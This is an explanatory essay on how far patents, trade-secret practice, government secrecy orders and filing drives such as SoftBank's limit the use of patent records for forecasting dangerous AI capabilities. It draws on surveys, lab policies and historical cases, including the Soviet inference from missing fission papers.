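# How reliable patents and official filings are for forecasting dangerous AI capabilities

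## What is being forecast, and what a patent shows

A patent is a time-limited legal right to stop other people from making, using or selling an invention. To get one, an inventor has to disclose how the invention works, so patent offices hold a large public record of technical work. Forecasters and security analysts sometimes search that record for early signs that artificial intelligence (AI) systems will soon have dangerous capabilities. These are abilities that could enable large-scale harm, such as autonomous hacking, help with biological weapons, or the automation of AI research.

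### Who needs the forecasts

Frontier labs, the companies that train the most advanced models, need forecasts because they have tied their safety measures to capability levels. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) dates back to September 2023. The first version, as the research organisation GovAI describes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, defined capability levels, listed the safeguards each would require, and committed the company to pause if it could not put them in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic rewrote the policy substantially in February 2026. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model that reaches the "High" threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. At the "Critical" threshold, it must also have safeguards during development. Safeguards take time to build, so a lab needs to know that a model is approaching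 a threshold before the model crosses it.

A voluntary European code has made this kind of forecasting a written commitment. Signatories to the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) commit to defining measurable risk tiers based on model capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. They must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has already reached. They may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, but they must state their assumptions. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed the full code, and xAI has signed only the safety chapter, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. For background information, Samwald and colleagues suggest methods such as literature reviews, expert interviews, and forecasts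 of computing use and algorithmic efficiency. Their open-ended list of examples does not include patents.

OpenAI made a forecast of roughly this kind in December 2025. Its GPT-5 model had scored 27% in August on a capture-the-flag exercise, a hacking test in which the player breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had scored 76% by November. Axios reported in *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) that OpenAI expected the trend to continue and was planning as though each new model could reach the company's High level.

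Governments and intelligence analysts have a harder job, because they often want to know about models they cannot test. *Warning lights on AI are blinking again*, an opinion piece in the Oman Observer, urges the US government to convene lab leaders and intelligence officials every week to review incidents and new capabilities, including those emerging in China. Patents appeal to analysts who cannot test a model, since anyone can read them without the developer's cooperation.

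All of these people need to know which ability is coming, whose system will have it, and when. A forecast like "China is advancing quickly in AI" specifies none of these. The ability has to be described fairly precisely. For example, in a template for lab safety frameworks, the evaluation group METR gives as one unacceptable tier a model that can carry out cyberattacks autonomously at a stated level of sophistication. The user matters too. The think tank CSIS points out in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* that the same model creates very different risks in the hands of a novice, a trained expert and a state programme, because each starts with different skills and equipment.

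### The life of a patent

*Patents and Artificial Intelligence* (Thomas and Murdick, 2020), a primer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes the patent system as an exchange. The inventor gets a right to exclude others, typically for 20 years from filing, and in return must describe the invention in enough detail for people skilled in the field to understand it and perhaps develop it further.

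This bargain leads people to treat patents as evidence of technical progress, because the law requires the invention to be new and the applicant has paid to file a dated technical description. Thomas and Murdick add that patents measure an output of research, while spending measures only an input. They also note that a patent must by definition describe technology, whereas other sources on a robot, for example, might focus on its commercial prospects or ethics.

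Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly statistical survey of the field, gives three AI patents as examples. One is a Chinese method for sharing computing resources among services in a cluster. Another is a US system that forecasts hazards and marks threatened infrastructure on maps. The third, from Meta, concerns virtual reality headsets, which block the wearer's view of the room. Cameras on the front of the headset can restore that view, but they sit several centimetres in front of the eyes, so Meta's inventors used neural networks to work out what the eyes would have seen.

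Meta first filed a provisional application, a placeholder that the US patent office does not examine, on 26 January 2022. That day is the invention's priority date. Examiners compare the invention with what was public before then, and later deadlines are counted from it. Meta filed the full application on 3 November 2022. The patent office published it on 27 July 2023, after the usual 18 months of confidentiality, as Meta's *Display system with machine learning (ml) based stereoscopic view synthesis* (2023). Outsiders could then read the application and see that Meta Platforms Technologies owned it, but the office had not yet granted a patent.

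The legal core of the document is its claims, the numbered sentences that state what the owner wants to stop others from doing. Meta's application has 20. Claim 1 is broad, covering a headset with at least one outward-facing camera and a processor that reconstructs the view by machine learning, using at least one of five listed techniques, such as depth estimation or image sharpening. Later claims are narrower. Claim 4 adds a formula for the width of the background strip that the eye should see but the camera cannot, and claim 7 specifies cameras between 5.4 and 10 centimetres apart. If an examiner refuses the broadest claim, the owner can fall back on the narrower ones.

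Examination decides what survives. The examiner checks that the invention is useful, new, not obvious to a practitioner, and of a type that the law allows people to patent. Thomas and Murdick call the process an extended negotiation. In Meta's case it ended on 18 February 2025, a little over three years after the priority date, when the office issued a patent under the same title to Xiao, Nouri and colleagues (2025). The abstract had changed along the way, from at least one camera to at least two. Only with the grant did Meta gain a right that it could enforce. (In its list of examples, Stanford HAI puts the year 2025 beside the number of the 2023 publication, for an invention whose priority date is in January 2022. Anyone assembling a timeline from such lists has to check which date they are looking at.)

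A patent applies only where an office has granted it, so companies often file in several places. Meta's invention also has a European application, under the same title, from Nouri, Lanman and colleagues. In December 2024 Meta filed a further US application that claims the 2022 priority date, and the office published it the following March as *Near eye display system with machine learning (ml) based stereo view synthesis* (Meta, 2025). The examiner's first response to this application, which the tracking site Prosecution Insights reproduces under *Near eye display system with machine learning (ML) based stereo view synthesis*, rejected the main claim as an obvious combination of two other headset applications. Analysts group all the documents for one invention into a patent family, so that the invention counts once. The database behind Thomas and Murdick's primer held 287,532 AI patent documents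 but only 155,770 families.

Analysts roughly measure a patent's influence by counting its forward citations, which are references to it in later patents. According to Stanford HAI, US patents receive over half of all citations to AI patents, while the United States accounts for about 12% of AI patents granted. Stanford HAI also warns that the link between citations and technological impact is disputed, and that patents disproportionately cite others from the same country. Most AI patents aren't cited for two or three years, so citation counts are more useful for studying past developments than for early warning.

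*NeuralPassthrough*, a July 2022 conference paper by Xiao, Nouri and colleagues, described the same system more than a year before Meta's patent application appeared. All four inventors are among the paper's authors, and it includes the formula from claim 4. It also reports simulations and experiments in which the method produced better images than earlier methods. This is a single case, from a research group that publishes freely, but an analyst who followed the group's papers would have known about the system sooner, and in more detail, than one who relied on the patent.

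### Testing an indicator

Patents compete with other kinds of evidence, such as papers, test scores and computing budgets. Four tests allow a fair comparison between them.

- Coverage of the actors that matter. An indicator should register the developers most likely to reach the capability first. If a leading lab files nothing, its patent record looks the same as that of a company with nothing to file.
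- Specificity to the capability. A rise in "AI patents" could come from headsets, hazard maps or cluster management. A forecaster worried about hacking needs a measure that moves with hacking ability and stays fairly still otherwise.
- Lead time. The signal has to reach the analyst before the capability arrives, with enough of a margin for someone to act. What counts is the date on which outsiders can see the evidence, which for Meta's application was 18 months after the first filing.
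- Resistance to manipulation. Developers and governments may have reasons to inflate a measure or to keep it low. Test scores are open to this as well, when the developer runs the test.

The likelihood ratio expresses how much a piece of evidence should change a forecast. It is the probability of seeing the evidence if a hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the hypothesis is false:

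LR = P(evidence | hypothesis true) ÷ P(evidence | hypothesis false)

The forecaster multiplies the earlier odds by this ratio to get the new odds. If the ratio is 1, the evidence doesn't change the odds, even if it looks striking.

In an invented example, an analyst thinks there is a 10% chance (odds of 1 to 9) that a developer will have a model capable of autonomous hacking within a year. The analyst then notices a surge in the developer's patent applications on automated security testing. Suppose such a surge would occur 60% of the time if the developer were close to the capability and 50% of the time if it were not, because software companies file on defensive tools anyway. The surge is then 1.2 times as likely if the developer is close, so the analyst multiplies the odds by 1.2 and the forecast rises from 10% to about 12%. If surges occurred only 6% of the time among developers who were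 not close, the ratio would be 10 and the forecast would rise to about 53%. The two forecasts differ only because of how often surges happen for other reasons, which a chart of rising patent counts leaves out.

Seeing no surge in patents would also offer little reassurance, because with the first set of numbers it would lower the forecast only to about 8%.

Three of the four tests affect this ratio. Poor coverage lowers the numerator, because developers who are close to the capability leave no trace. Poor specificity raises the denominator, and manipulation can do either. The ratio does not include lead time, so even a ratio of 100 is no use as a warning if the evidence becomes public after the model does.

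### Effort, value and capability

Much of the confusion about patents as evidence comes from running together three different things that they might measure.

One is inventive effort, meaning how much research an organisation is doing and on what. Patents have been used for this the longest. Thomas and Murdick give the example of Japanese carmakers filing more applications on transmissions while German ones move toward combustion. In a stable industry, an analyst could tell from this where each country was concentrating its research, but not whose transmissions were better. Thomas and Murdick stress that AI is far from a stable industry.

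Another is commercial value. Stanford HAI presents patents as a view of "applied innovation and commercial development", and owners reveal something about their expectations when they pay to file in Europe as well as at home. But value depends on markets, so a modest trick that every headset maker needs could be worth more than a brilliant invention with no buyers. Many of enthusiasts' claims for patent analysis are about effort and value. IPWatchdog's *Every Patent Is a Spy Report*, an opinion piece from August 2026, argues that portfolios reveal corporate strategy, recruiting trends and future products. That is plausible, but the piece offers no data, and a company's product plans are only indirect evidence of what its models can do.

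Capability is what a system can do when someone tries it. OpenAI's 27% and 76% were measurements of capability, even if the measurements were flawed. The 20 claims in Meta's patent also contain many figures, but these are camera spacings, viewing angles and frame rates. They describe how to build the invention, not how well it performs.

Patent counts might give some warning of new capabilities if effort eventually produces them, but whether they do is an empirical question. This use of patents assumes that filings track the particular work that makes models more capable, which is harder to assume for general-purpose models. A headset can reconstruct a room because engineers set out to solve that problem, and a lawyer can define their solution in a patent claim. A language model, however, may get better at hacking because it has become better at programming and at working for long stretches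 unaided, with no separate hacking invention to patent. Even where there is an invention, its owner still has to decide whether to disclose it.

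## Inventions that are kept secret

An inventor who decides against a patent can keep the invention as a trade secret, which is valuable information that its owner keeps confidential. A trade secret lasts until outsiders find out. Unlike a patent holder, the owner cannot stop a rival who works out the same thing independently.

### Patent or trade secret

Companies often have less reason to patent a new production method than a new product, because copying is harder to detect. A company can buy a rival's headset and take it apart, but it can't easily see the methods used inside the rival's factory. If it can't detect copying, it can't enforce its patent, which then does little more than publish the invention. Cohen, Nelson and Walsh (2000), in *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets*, found that US manufacturers considered patents less effective for new processes than for new products, and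 attributed this to the difficulty of detecting infringement. One chemical company researcher told them that if a process is hard to police, "we'll take a second look before patenting."

The lawyers will also ask how quickly the method will go out of date. Meta waited three years for an enforceable right to its headset invention. A right that takes that long is useless if the whole field has already dropped the technique, and a head start of a few months may be all the protection such a technique needs.

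Finally, companies have to consider what a patent would reveal. A chemical executive asked Cohen and colleagues, "Will a patent teach our competitors and give the shop away?" Rivals can read the patent and look for a variant that the claims don't cover, or use the method in countries where the company never filed. Disclosure does the most damage when copying is hard to detect, because a rival can then infringe the patent with little risk.

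These considerations favour secrecy for most of what goes into a frontier AI model. A developer carries out its training recipe (the order in which it feeds data to the model, the settings, and the later rounds of tuning) on its own servers. Customers see only the finished model, and it would be hard to prove from the model's answers which recipe produced it. Recipes also change from one generation of models to the next.

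Training data may keep its value for longer, since a good collection of worked solutions can help train several models in a row. A long useful life normally makes a patent more worthwhile, and a company can seek one on a method of building a data set. But the company would struggle to show that a rival had copied the method, because rivals also assemble their data in private.

Model weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that store what a model has learned in training. They are the output of a process, so they offer little for a patent claim to describe. Publishing them would also give away the model. The owner's main worry is theft of the file, which a patent does little to prevent.

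Reinforcement learning environments are practice tasks that automatically score a model's attempts. They may be the most revealing inventions for a forecaster, because a developer that builds thousands of hacking exercises for its model is presumably trying to make it better at hacking. A patent on them would show competitors which skills the developer was working on, and the developer could hardly ever find out whether a competitor had built similar exercises.

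A lab has more reason to patent product features, such as an editing tool or voice interface, than the methods it used to make its model capable. Users can already see much of what a patent on a feature would disclose, and the lab can spot a rival's imitation. A lab that reasons this way will patent parts of its product and keep those methods secret.

### How firms rank secrecy against patents

Cohen and colleagues provide some of the best-known evidence that companies think like this. In 1994 they sent a questionnaire to the managers of 3,240 industrial research labs in US manufacturing and got 1,478 replies. They analysed 1,165, leaving out the smallest firms. For each form of protection, the managers estimated the share of their lab's innovations over the previous three years for which it had effectively preserved the firm's competitive advantage.

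On average, managers credited secrecy and lead time (being first to market) with each protecting just over half of their new products, and patents scored lowest among the major forms of protection. For new processes, secrecy ranked clearly first, and patents scored even lower than they did for products. Managers in drugs and medical equipment credited patents with protecting more than half of their new products, but another method scored higher even in those industries.

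The managers also explained why they had not patented the most recent invention they had held back. They most often cited competitors' ability to legally invent around a patent. For 24% of the managers, the most important reason was the information that a patent application discloses.

Cohen and colleagues compared their 1994 results with a 1983 survey by researchers at Yale, across 33 industries and using only the larger firms in their own sample. Secrecy ranked first or second for protecting products in none of these industries in 1983, but in 24 of them in 1994. They could not explain the change. They checked whether their wording had caused it, partly by looking at a pilot survey that the National Science Foundation ran in 1995. In that survey, 236 firms rated the importance of each method on a scale like Yale's, and secrecy came just behind lead time and well ahead of patents.

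These surveys are three decades old and the main one covers manufacturers, so the percentages don't carry over to AI labs. The reasoning about processes probably does, since training a model is about as invisible to outsiders as running a chemical plant. The scores also count every innovation equally. Cohen and colleagues warn that a method might effectively protect only a tenth of a firm's innovations and still protect most of the value of all its innovations.

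Managers in Japan who answered the same survey questions at about the same time rated secrecy as the least effective major form of protection and patents as among the most effective. Two countries with equally inventive labs could therefore have very different patent records.

Firms can also patent some elements of an invention and keep others secret. Cohen and colleagues cite research on chemical companies that do this. A patent on an AI system could likewise be accurate but leave out the part that makes the system work well.

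### What AI developers have patented

OpenAI's patent portfolio roughly fits this reasoning. In late 2025 WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, counted 35 OpenAI patent filings worldwide. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had 1,083 patent families in generative AI alone. OpenAI's filings covered product features such as code generation, image generation, text editing and interfaces that handle more than one kind of input, but not the underlying model architectures. WIPO concluded that the company relies mainly on trade secrets and speed, and only secondarily on patents.

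The portfolio is also recent. The patent data company IFI CLAIMS found fewer than five OpenAI patents when it first looked in 2024, more than a year after ChatGPT launched. By early 2025 it found 39, according to its *Tracking the evolution of AI with patents*. WIPO counted fewer later that year, so the two organisations must have counted differently. An analyst relying on patents in 2024 would have mistaken one of the world's most advanced AI developers for a minor one.

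OpenAI has moved quickly to get the patents it does want. *OpenAI's large language model (LLM) patents* (2024), a post on the intellectual property law blog IPKat, found that nine of the company's published US applications had already become patents, some within nine or ten months of filing. Getting a patent this fast costs extra and sacrifices some of its term. IPKat speculated that the motive was lawsuits or licensing negotiations. A US patent becomes public when it is granted, so the patents granted this quickly came out well before the usual 18 months, and OpenAI was evidently not trying to hide their contents.

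In *Our approach to patents* (2025), OpenAI pledges to "only use our patents defensively", as long as the other party does not threaten or bring a claim against OpenAI, help someone else do so, or "engage in activities that harm us or our users." The last exception is broad. Lawyers who spoke to Bloomberg Law for *OpenAI Patent Pledge Hints at Broader Infringement Suit Strategy* (2024) thought the pledge might be a sign that OpenAI was preparing for lawsuits. The law professor Shubha Ghosh doubted that it was clearly binding, according to Syracuse University College of Law's *Professor Shubha Ghosh Discusses OpenAI's Recent Patent Pledge*. Ghosh added that it does not limit OpenAI's rights under trade secret, copyright or contract law. The pledge may therefore reassure competitors about lawsuits, but it does not make OpenAI's confidential work public.

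Records show even fewer patent filings by other leading developers. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Anthropic* page lists no AI patents filed by the company between 2014 and 2024. PatentVest, a patent analysis firm, says that Anthropic now owns about seventeen patent families but originally filed only about one, on an agent that operates a computer. It bought nearly all the others, the oldest of which name IBM and date from years before Anthropic existed. If PatentVest is right, an analyst who counts patents by their current owner would credit Anthropic with research that other companies did. IFI CLAIMS's *AI Patents Break 100,000 Grants Milestone* (2026) reports no AI patents or applications for Elon Musk's xAI.

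The Chinese developer DeepSeek is the clearest case of a company reaching a capability with almost no patent filings. In January 2025 it presented a model that it said matched one of OpenAI's reasoning models at a fraction of the cost, and the stock market lost about $1 trillion in value in a day. IFI CLAIMS then searched for the company's patents and found one application, from March 2024, for a method of building a data set to train AI models. A DeepSeek subsidiary had filed it only in China, jointly with several related companies.

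IFI CLAIMS also looked at the patents of those related companies. It found 26, mostly on matters like switching between programs and allocating computing resources, and assumed that DeepSeek was probably interested in the same areas. That may be true, but many software companies work on these problems. An analyst could not have predicted from the application or the 26 patents that a strong and cheap reasoning model was coming. A company with few patents may be secretive, or it may have chosen to publish in some other way. DeepSeek, for example, releases its model weights for anyone to download.

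### Government secrecy orders

In the United States, the government can also impose secrecy on inventors who do file. Sierra IP Law's *Invention Secrecy Act of 1951* explains the procedure. The patent office screens every new application, including provisional ones, and sends any that look sensitive to a defence agency. If the agency decides that disclosure would harm national security, the office must issue a secrecy order. It then neither publishes the application nor grants the patent. An inventor who knowingly discloses the invention risks a fine of up to $10,000 and up to two years in prison.

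An order lasts a year, but the agency can renew it year after year. The mildest orders forbid export but let the owner share the invention for legitimate business purposes, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy* page. Under stricter orders, the owner must treat the application's contents like any other classified material (patent office notice, Federal Register, 2025). The law also covers inventions that a private person or company developed without government money.

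The patent office publishes totals for secrecy orders. The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity* table shows 6,471 in force at the end of September 2024. The office had imposed 356 new orders in the preceding twelve months, up from 125 the year before and 45 in fiscal 2020. The Navy and Air Force sponsored 281 of the 356. *Your patent sucks* (Hansen, 2026), a video by a practising patent attorney, gives a more recent figure of 6,543 orders in force.

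The totals don't break these orders down by technology, so the public can't tell how many concern AI. The Federation of American Scientists noted after the 2018 figures came out that the government had not released its current criteria. The jump to 356 might reflect military AI, new sonar equipment or a change in how the agencies review applications, so it should barely change a forecast about any particular capability.

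Secrecy orders probably conceal much more of what military contractors do than of what frontier labs do. Hansen had not encountered an order in over 25 years of practice, and says that they mostly arise when a company develops a technology together with the government. An order can only apply to a patent application, so it does not cover a training recipe that a lab never tried to patent. However, agencies choose which applications to withhold because the inventions could be dangerous in the wrong hands, so the missing applications are the ones that a threat assessor most wants to see.

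The US government used this power heavily during the Second World War. The patent office ordered more than 11,000 applications into secrecy and released nearly all of them when the war ended. In *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, Gross (2019) studied these inventions using the archives of the agencies that had advised the patent office. Gross identified 8,475 of the secret applications and compared them with another 20,000 that the agencies had reviewed but left open.

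The orders fell most heavily on fields such as radar, cryptography, synthetic materials and nuclear energy. In the ten most affected patent classes, they covered more than half of all new filings at the height of the war. Anyone tracking American military technology through published patents would have missed most new work in the most important fields.

Gross tested whether the secrecy held by tracking words that had first appeared in the titles of secret patents, such as "radar" and "fission", in other patents and in millions of scanned books. Before 1945 these words were no more common than words from patents that had stayed open. Their use jumped after the orders ended and stayed high. Use of words from applications that the agencies had reviewed and left open did not jump, which suggests that lifting the secrecy caused the increase.

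Firms that had received many secrecy orders moved their patenting away from the affected fields, and this shift lasted beyond the war, until at least 1960. It came mainly from firms that had no part in the government's wartime research. A later analyst could easily have mistaken the shift for a loss of interest in the technology.

### The missing fission papers

Efforts to keep an invention secret can sometimes reveal it. The best-known example began with the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard, who had worried about nuclear weapons since the early 1930s. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* recounts that Szilard patented the idea of a nuclear chain reaction and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. After uranium fission was discovered, he urged physicists outside the dictatorships to stop publishing on it. Enrico Fermi's first response was "Nuts!", and Frédéric Joliot's group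 in Paris published anyway. The physicists' self-censorship did not become fairly complete until 1940.

Georgy Flyorov, a young Soviet physicist, had helped discover in 1940 that uranium nuclei sometimes split without any outside trigger. Soviet nuclear research stopped during the German invasion, and he wanted it to start again. He found that American journals were no longer carrying new papers on nuclear physics, according to a New York Review of Books review of David Holloway's history of the Soviet bomb. He correctly concluded that the United States had a secret project, and in April 1942 he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet one.

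The letter may not have changed much. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov* profile says it is unclear whether Stalin ever saw it. Soviet intelligence had in any case obtained the Maud Report, in which a British committee had judged an atomic bomb feasible. The Wilson Center's introduction to a later letter by Kurchatov, the physicist who led the Soviet programme, says scientists and intelligence reports both led Stalin to start a small programme in late 1942 or early 1943. Flyorov also could not tell from the silence how far the Americans had got. When he wrote, they had not yet built a working reactor, and the first bomb test was three years away.

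Even so, it was a good inference. American physicists had been publishing steadily on fission, most of them thought secrecy was contrary to the spirit of science, and they had no product to protect. When a whole country stopped publishing on a promising subject, there were few innocent explanations.

Nuclear physicists could also have stopped publishing because they had left for other war work. In the Soviet Union, most of them had left nuclear research for this reason by 1941. An American who read Soviet journals in early 1942 and reasoned as Flyorov did would have inferred a Soviet bomb project that did not yet exist.

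Szilard had drawn a similar conclusion from much weaker evidence. In January 1939 a secretary at Columbia University opened a telegram from Paris by mistake. Szilard learned that it described Joliot's experiments as secret, and he took this to mean that Joliot was working on fission. Joliot was doing so by then, but the telegram was probably about something else, because the colleague it was addressed to had left Paris before the fission experiments began. Szilard's guess was right, but ordinary secrecy could explain the telegram, because scientists had always kept unfinished results quiet so that nobody could beat them to publication.

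An analyst interpreting silence from AI labs is closer to Szilard's position than to Flyorov's, because the silence is weak evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that fission papers would stop 90% of the time if there were a bomb project and 10% of the time if there were not. Their disappearance is then nine times as likely if the project exists, which raises a 10% estimate to 50%. Suppose also that an AI lab would publish nothing about its hacking research 95% of the time if it were close to a dangerous capability and 90% of the time if it were not, because it keeps most of its methods from competitors anyway. Its silence is then only about 1.06 times as likely if it is close, which raises a 10% estimate to 10.5%.

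A lab's silence on a subject would be more informative if the lab had published on it before, particularly if it kept publishing on everything else. The lab may have stopped because it made a discovery or because it is about to sell a security product. It may also have adopted a policy of withholding anything that could help attackers, much as Szilard wanted physicists to do before anyone knew whether a bomb was possible.

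Such a break is particularly hard to spot in patents. Flyorov was following journals to which physicists had been sending their results as they got them. The 18-month delay in publishing patents would keep an analyst from noticing that a lab had stopped filing until long afterwards, and most frontier labs have filed too few for a pause to stand out. A halt in publication would be stronger evidence if it came from a university group or a military institute that had no product to sell and had published regularly on one narrow subject.

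## Why organisations file patents

Secrecy leaves gaps in the patent record, but some organisations file many applications without having learned to build anything new. If this happens often, filings are fairly likely to surge whether or not there is a new capability, so a surge should hardly change a forecast.

The standard reason to file a patent is to stop others from copying an invention. Even patents filed for this reason can increase in number when AI capabilities have not improved. Once a lab has released a language model, a bank, an insurer and a carmaker can all build products on it, and each can apply for a patent on its own use. An analyst would see a sharp rise in language-model patents, all of which depended on a model that anyone could already test.

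Companies also file patents for reasons that have less to do with the technology. They may want to be able to countersue a competitor, or to trade their patents for permission to use the competitor's. They may also want to impress investors, or their managers may have filing targets to meet.

### Patents as bargaining chips

The classic study of these motives, *The patent paradox revisited* (Hall and Ziedonis, 2001), is about the computer chip industry. In the 1983 and 1994 surveys that Cohen and colleagues compared, research managers at chip companies rated patents among the least effective ways to protect their inventions, yet the companies were patenting more and more. Hall and Ziedonis calculated that the industry obtained about 0.3 patents per million dollars of research spending in 1982 and about 0.6 in 1992, after adjusting for inflation. The ratio hardly changed in manufacturing as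 a whole, and it fell in pharmaceuticals.

To find out why, Hall and Ziedonis interviewed patent managers and executives in 1998 at four companies that manufactured chips and three that only designed them. They also assembled records on 95 publicly traded US chip companies from 1979 to 1995 and matched the companies' 17,228 patents to their accounts.

Several manufacturers were "harvesting" old inventions by patenting them years later. One had owned 30 patents in 1990, had since filed over 300 applications in a single year, and aimed to own 1,000 patents by 2000. Another went from around 100 applications in 1993 to over 650 in 1996, while its research budget stayed fairly stable. An interviewee said there had been "a lot of patentable inventions sitting around" that the company hadn't spent the time or money to patent. Someone who saw only the application counts might have mistaken this backlog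 for a sixfold rise in new inventions.

The interviewees traced the change to the courts. In 1982 the United States set up a single appeals court for patent cases, which proved friendly to patent owners. Polaroid then won a patent suit against Kodak that brought it almost $1 billion in damages and shut Kodak out of the instant-camera business. Until then, some chip companies had expected to pay only royalties for past use if they infringed a patent. Now they had to worry that a judge would stop their production. A leading chip factory cost about $100 million in the early 1980s and over $1 billion by the mid-1990s, and losing a week's output could cost millions.

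A single chip can contain hundreds or thousands of patentable technologies, so no manufacturer could be sure of avoiding everyone else's patents. Manufacturers therefore built up their own portfolios and swapped rights with one another, an arrangement called cross-licensing. A company with few patents to swap had to pay for licences. One executive estimated that a new manufacturer would need to spend $100 million to $200 million on licences for basic manufacturing principles, and that these licences would transfer no currently useful technology. Several interviewees said that because patents are so hard to value, some negotiators just count them. That gives companies a reason to patent trivial inventions.

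The chip design companies had no factories to protect, and mostly wanted strong rights in small markets. Patents had also helped them attract investors when they were starting up. A venture capitalist may struggle to judge a chip design, but can see that a company owns a right to it. Patent counts could therefore rise whenever investors have money to spend, even if the technology has not advanced.

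To test these accounts on the larger sample, Hall and Ziedonis used a standard model of how many patents a company produces:

E[p | X] = exp(Xβ + γ)

Here p is the number of successful applications a company makes in a given year, X is its research spending, size and other characteristics, and β is how much each of those matters. The last term, γ, varies by year but is the same for every company. It shows whether companies in general are patenting more than their research spending and size would predict. If γ rises by 0.69, a company that has not changed will, on average, make twice as many successful applications, because exp(0.69) is about 2.

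The upward trend remained after they allowed for companies entering and leaving the industry. New companies did patent more intensively than old ones, but most of the increase came from companies with expensive factories, as the interviews had suggested.

In 1998, the economists Kortum and Lerner studied the whole US patent surge and concluded by elimination that it came from companies getting better at research, rather than from changes in the courts. If they were right, the extra patents reflected extra inventions. Hall and Ziedonis looked for this in the chip industry and found that companies had mainly improved how they managed their patents, rather than how they ran their laboratories. Their study is the better guide to chips because it follows individual companies, while Kortum and Lerner used totals. However, it leaves out large diversified companies like IBM and all foreign manufacturers.

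Frontier labs are in a similar position to the chip manufacturers. They depend on very expensive data centres, and their products combine many techniques that other companies may have patented. OpenAI's pledge to use its patents only defensively and Anthropic's purchases of other companies' patents would both make sense for companies that expect to bargain over patents. One large court award against a lab could set off a race for patents across the industry, and the number of AI patents would jump without any change in the models.

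### SoftBank's filing drive

SoftBank, a Japanese investment and telecommunications group, is the world's largest owner of generative AI patents by WIPO's count, with 2,985 patent families. It filed virtually all of them in 2023, and they were published in 2025.

Japan's generative AI patent families rose from 398 in 2023 to 3,835 in 2025, and the country overtook South Korea to rank third. WIPO says that this growth would have been much more modest without SoftBank. By rough subtraction, everyone else in Japan accounted for about 850 families in 2025, which is still around twice the country's 2023 total. Worldwide, the number of new families rose from 18,862 in 2024 to 37,808 in 2025, and SoftBank supplied roughly a sixth of the increase.

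In June 2023, SoftBank's founder and chief executive, Masayoshi Son, told shareholders why and how he was filing patents. According to the transcript, SoftBank Group's *第43回定時株主総会* (2023), he had spent several days in tears the previous autumn, wondering what his career had amounted to, and had decided that he wanted to be an "architect" of humanity's future. He said he had come up with 630 inventions in the eight months since, and that five patent firms were working for him personally because one could not keep up. When he woke at three or four in the morning with an idea, he sent a photograph of his notebook to his office, where staff working in three shifts replied within five minutes and started the paperwork.

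In his *CEO Message* (2023) the following month, Son expected most of the ideas to "turn out to be duds", though he firmly believed that some would be gems. Son described invention as imagining something that does not yet exist and giving it shape, and most of his 630 ideas concerned AI that would far surpass human intelligence. Anyone searching patents for signs of such AI might therefore find many from SoftBank.

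He also told the shareholders that he would keep some ideas unpublished and go straight to making products, because publication would reveal them to competitors. If he did, SoftBank's published applications leave out some of the ideas he thought worth keeping secret.

Reputation may have been one motive. At the same meeting, the company reported a net loss of ¥970.1 billion for the year. Son brought up the theory that he had been hiding out of embarrassment over the losses, and said he had in fact been very busy. He presented the number of his inventions to investors as good news, though he never said he filed patents to impress them.

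SoftBank also held a contest in which employees proposed uses for generative AI. It offered ¥25 million in prizes, shared among roughly the top 3,000 entries, and drew about 52,000 ideas in ten days. Son doesn't connect these ideas to the 2,985 patent families in either of his accounts. SoftBank (2025) did link ideas to patents in the rules for a later contest, open to students. Entrants hand over the right to patent their ideas, the group's intellectual property team may file applications, and the inventors do not get to review the text. But that contest closed in October 2025, too late for WIPO's count, and its rules don't show what happened to the employees' ideas in 2023. Son's own ideas, about a thousand a year, would not account for the total unless many of them led to several applications each.

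A rise in patent filings can come almost entirely from one company's filing drive. Patent Integration's *5L010 管理・経営技術 Patent Trends* covers a Japanese patent category for management and business technology, which is not specific to AI. Filings rose from 2,573 in 2023 to 8,265 in 2024. SoftBank Group's filings rose from 411 to 5,977, while everyone else's rose about 6%, from 2,162 to 2,288. An analyst who saw only the total would have concluded that Japanese work on management technology had more than tripled.

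(WIPO places SoftBank's generative AI filings in 2023, while Patent Integration dates most of these to 2024. The two sets of patents are not the same. It is also possible that SoftBank filed early versions in 2023 and fuller ones within a year, which would let it keep the earlier priority date.)

WIPO sees SoftBank's rise as part of the company's strategic turn towards AI, which includes large computing platforms in Japan and a leading role in Stargate, a data centre project in the United States. SoftBank is spending heavily on this, but a company can buy computers and employ patent attorneys without being close to any particular capability. The filings do not indicate what SoftBank's systems could do in 2023.

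### Subsidies and targets in China

Son decided on SoftBank's patent drive himself, whereas in China officials have encouraged filing across the whole economy. Local governments refunded patent fees and paid bonuses for granted patents, and the national plan for 2011 to 2015 set a target of 3.3 invention patents per 10,000 people. An applicant who gets back more than the cost of filing has a reason to patent a worthless invention or to split one invention into several applications.

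In *AI Patents in the United States and China*, Fang, Gu and colleagues (2026) count 183,302 AI patents granted in China in 2023, 3.8 times the 48,197 granted in the United States. But China also granted 3.9 times as many patents of all kinds, and AI accounted for about a fifth of the total in both countries. Whatever inflates Chinese patenting as a whole could therefore account for China's lead in AI patents that year.

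The share of this that comes from subsidies is harder to establish. In a 2015 study that Fang and colleagues cite, Dang and Motohashi estimated that subsidies had raised Chinese patent counts by more than 30%. They also found that companies' patent counts rose with their research spending, so the counts still gave some indication of research activity.

The Chinese government came to share some of the critics' concerns. In January 2021 the patent office told local governments to stop subsidising applications by the end of June, and to phase out payments for granted patents by 2025. The five-year plan that began in 2021 replaced the old target with one for "high-value" patents.

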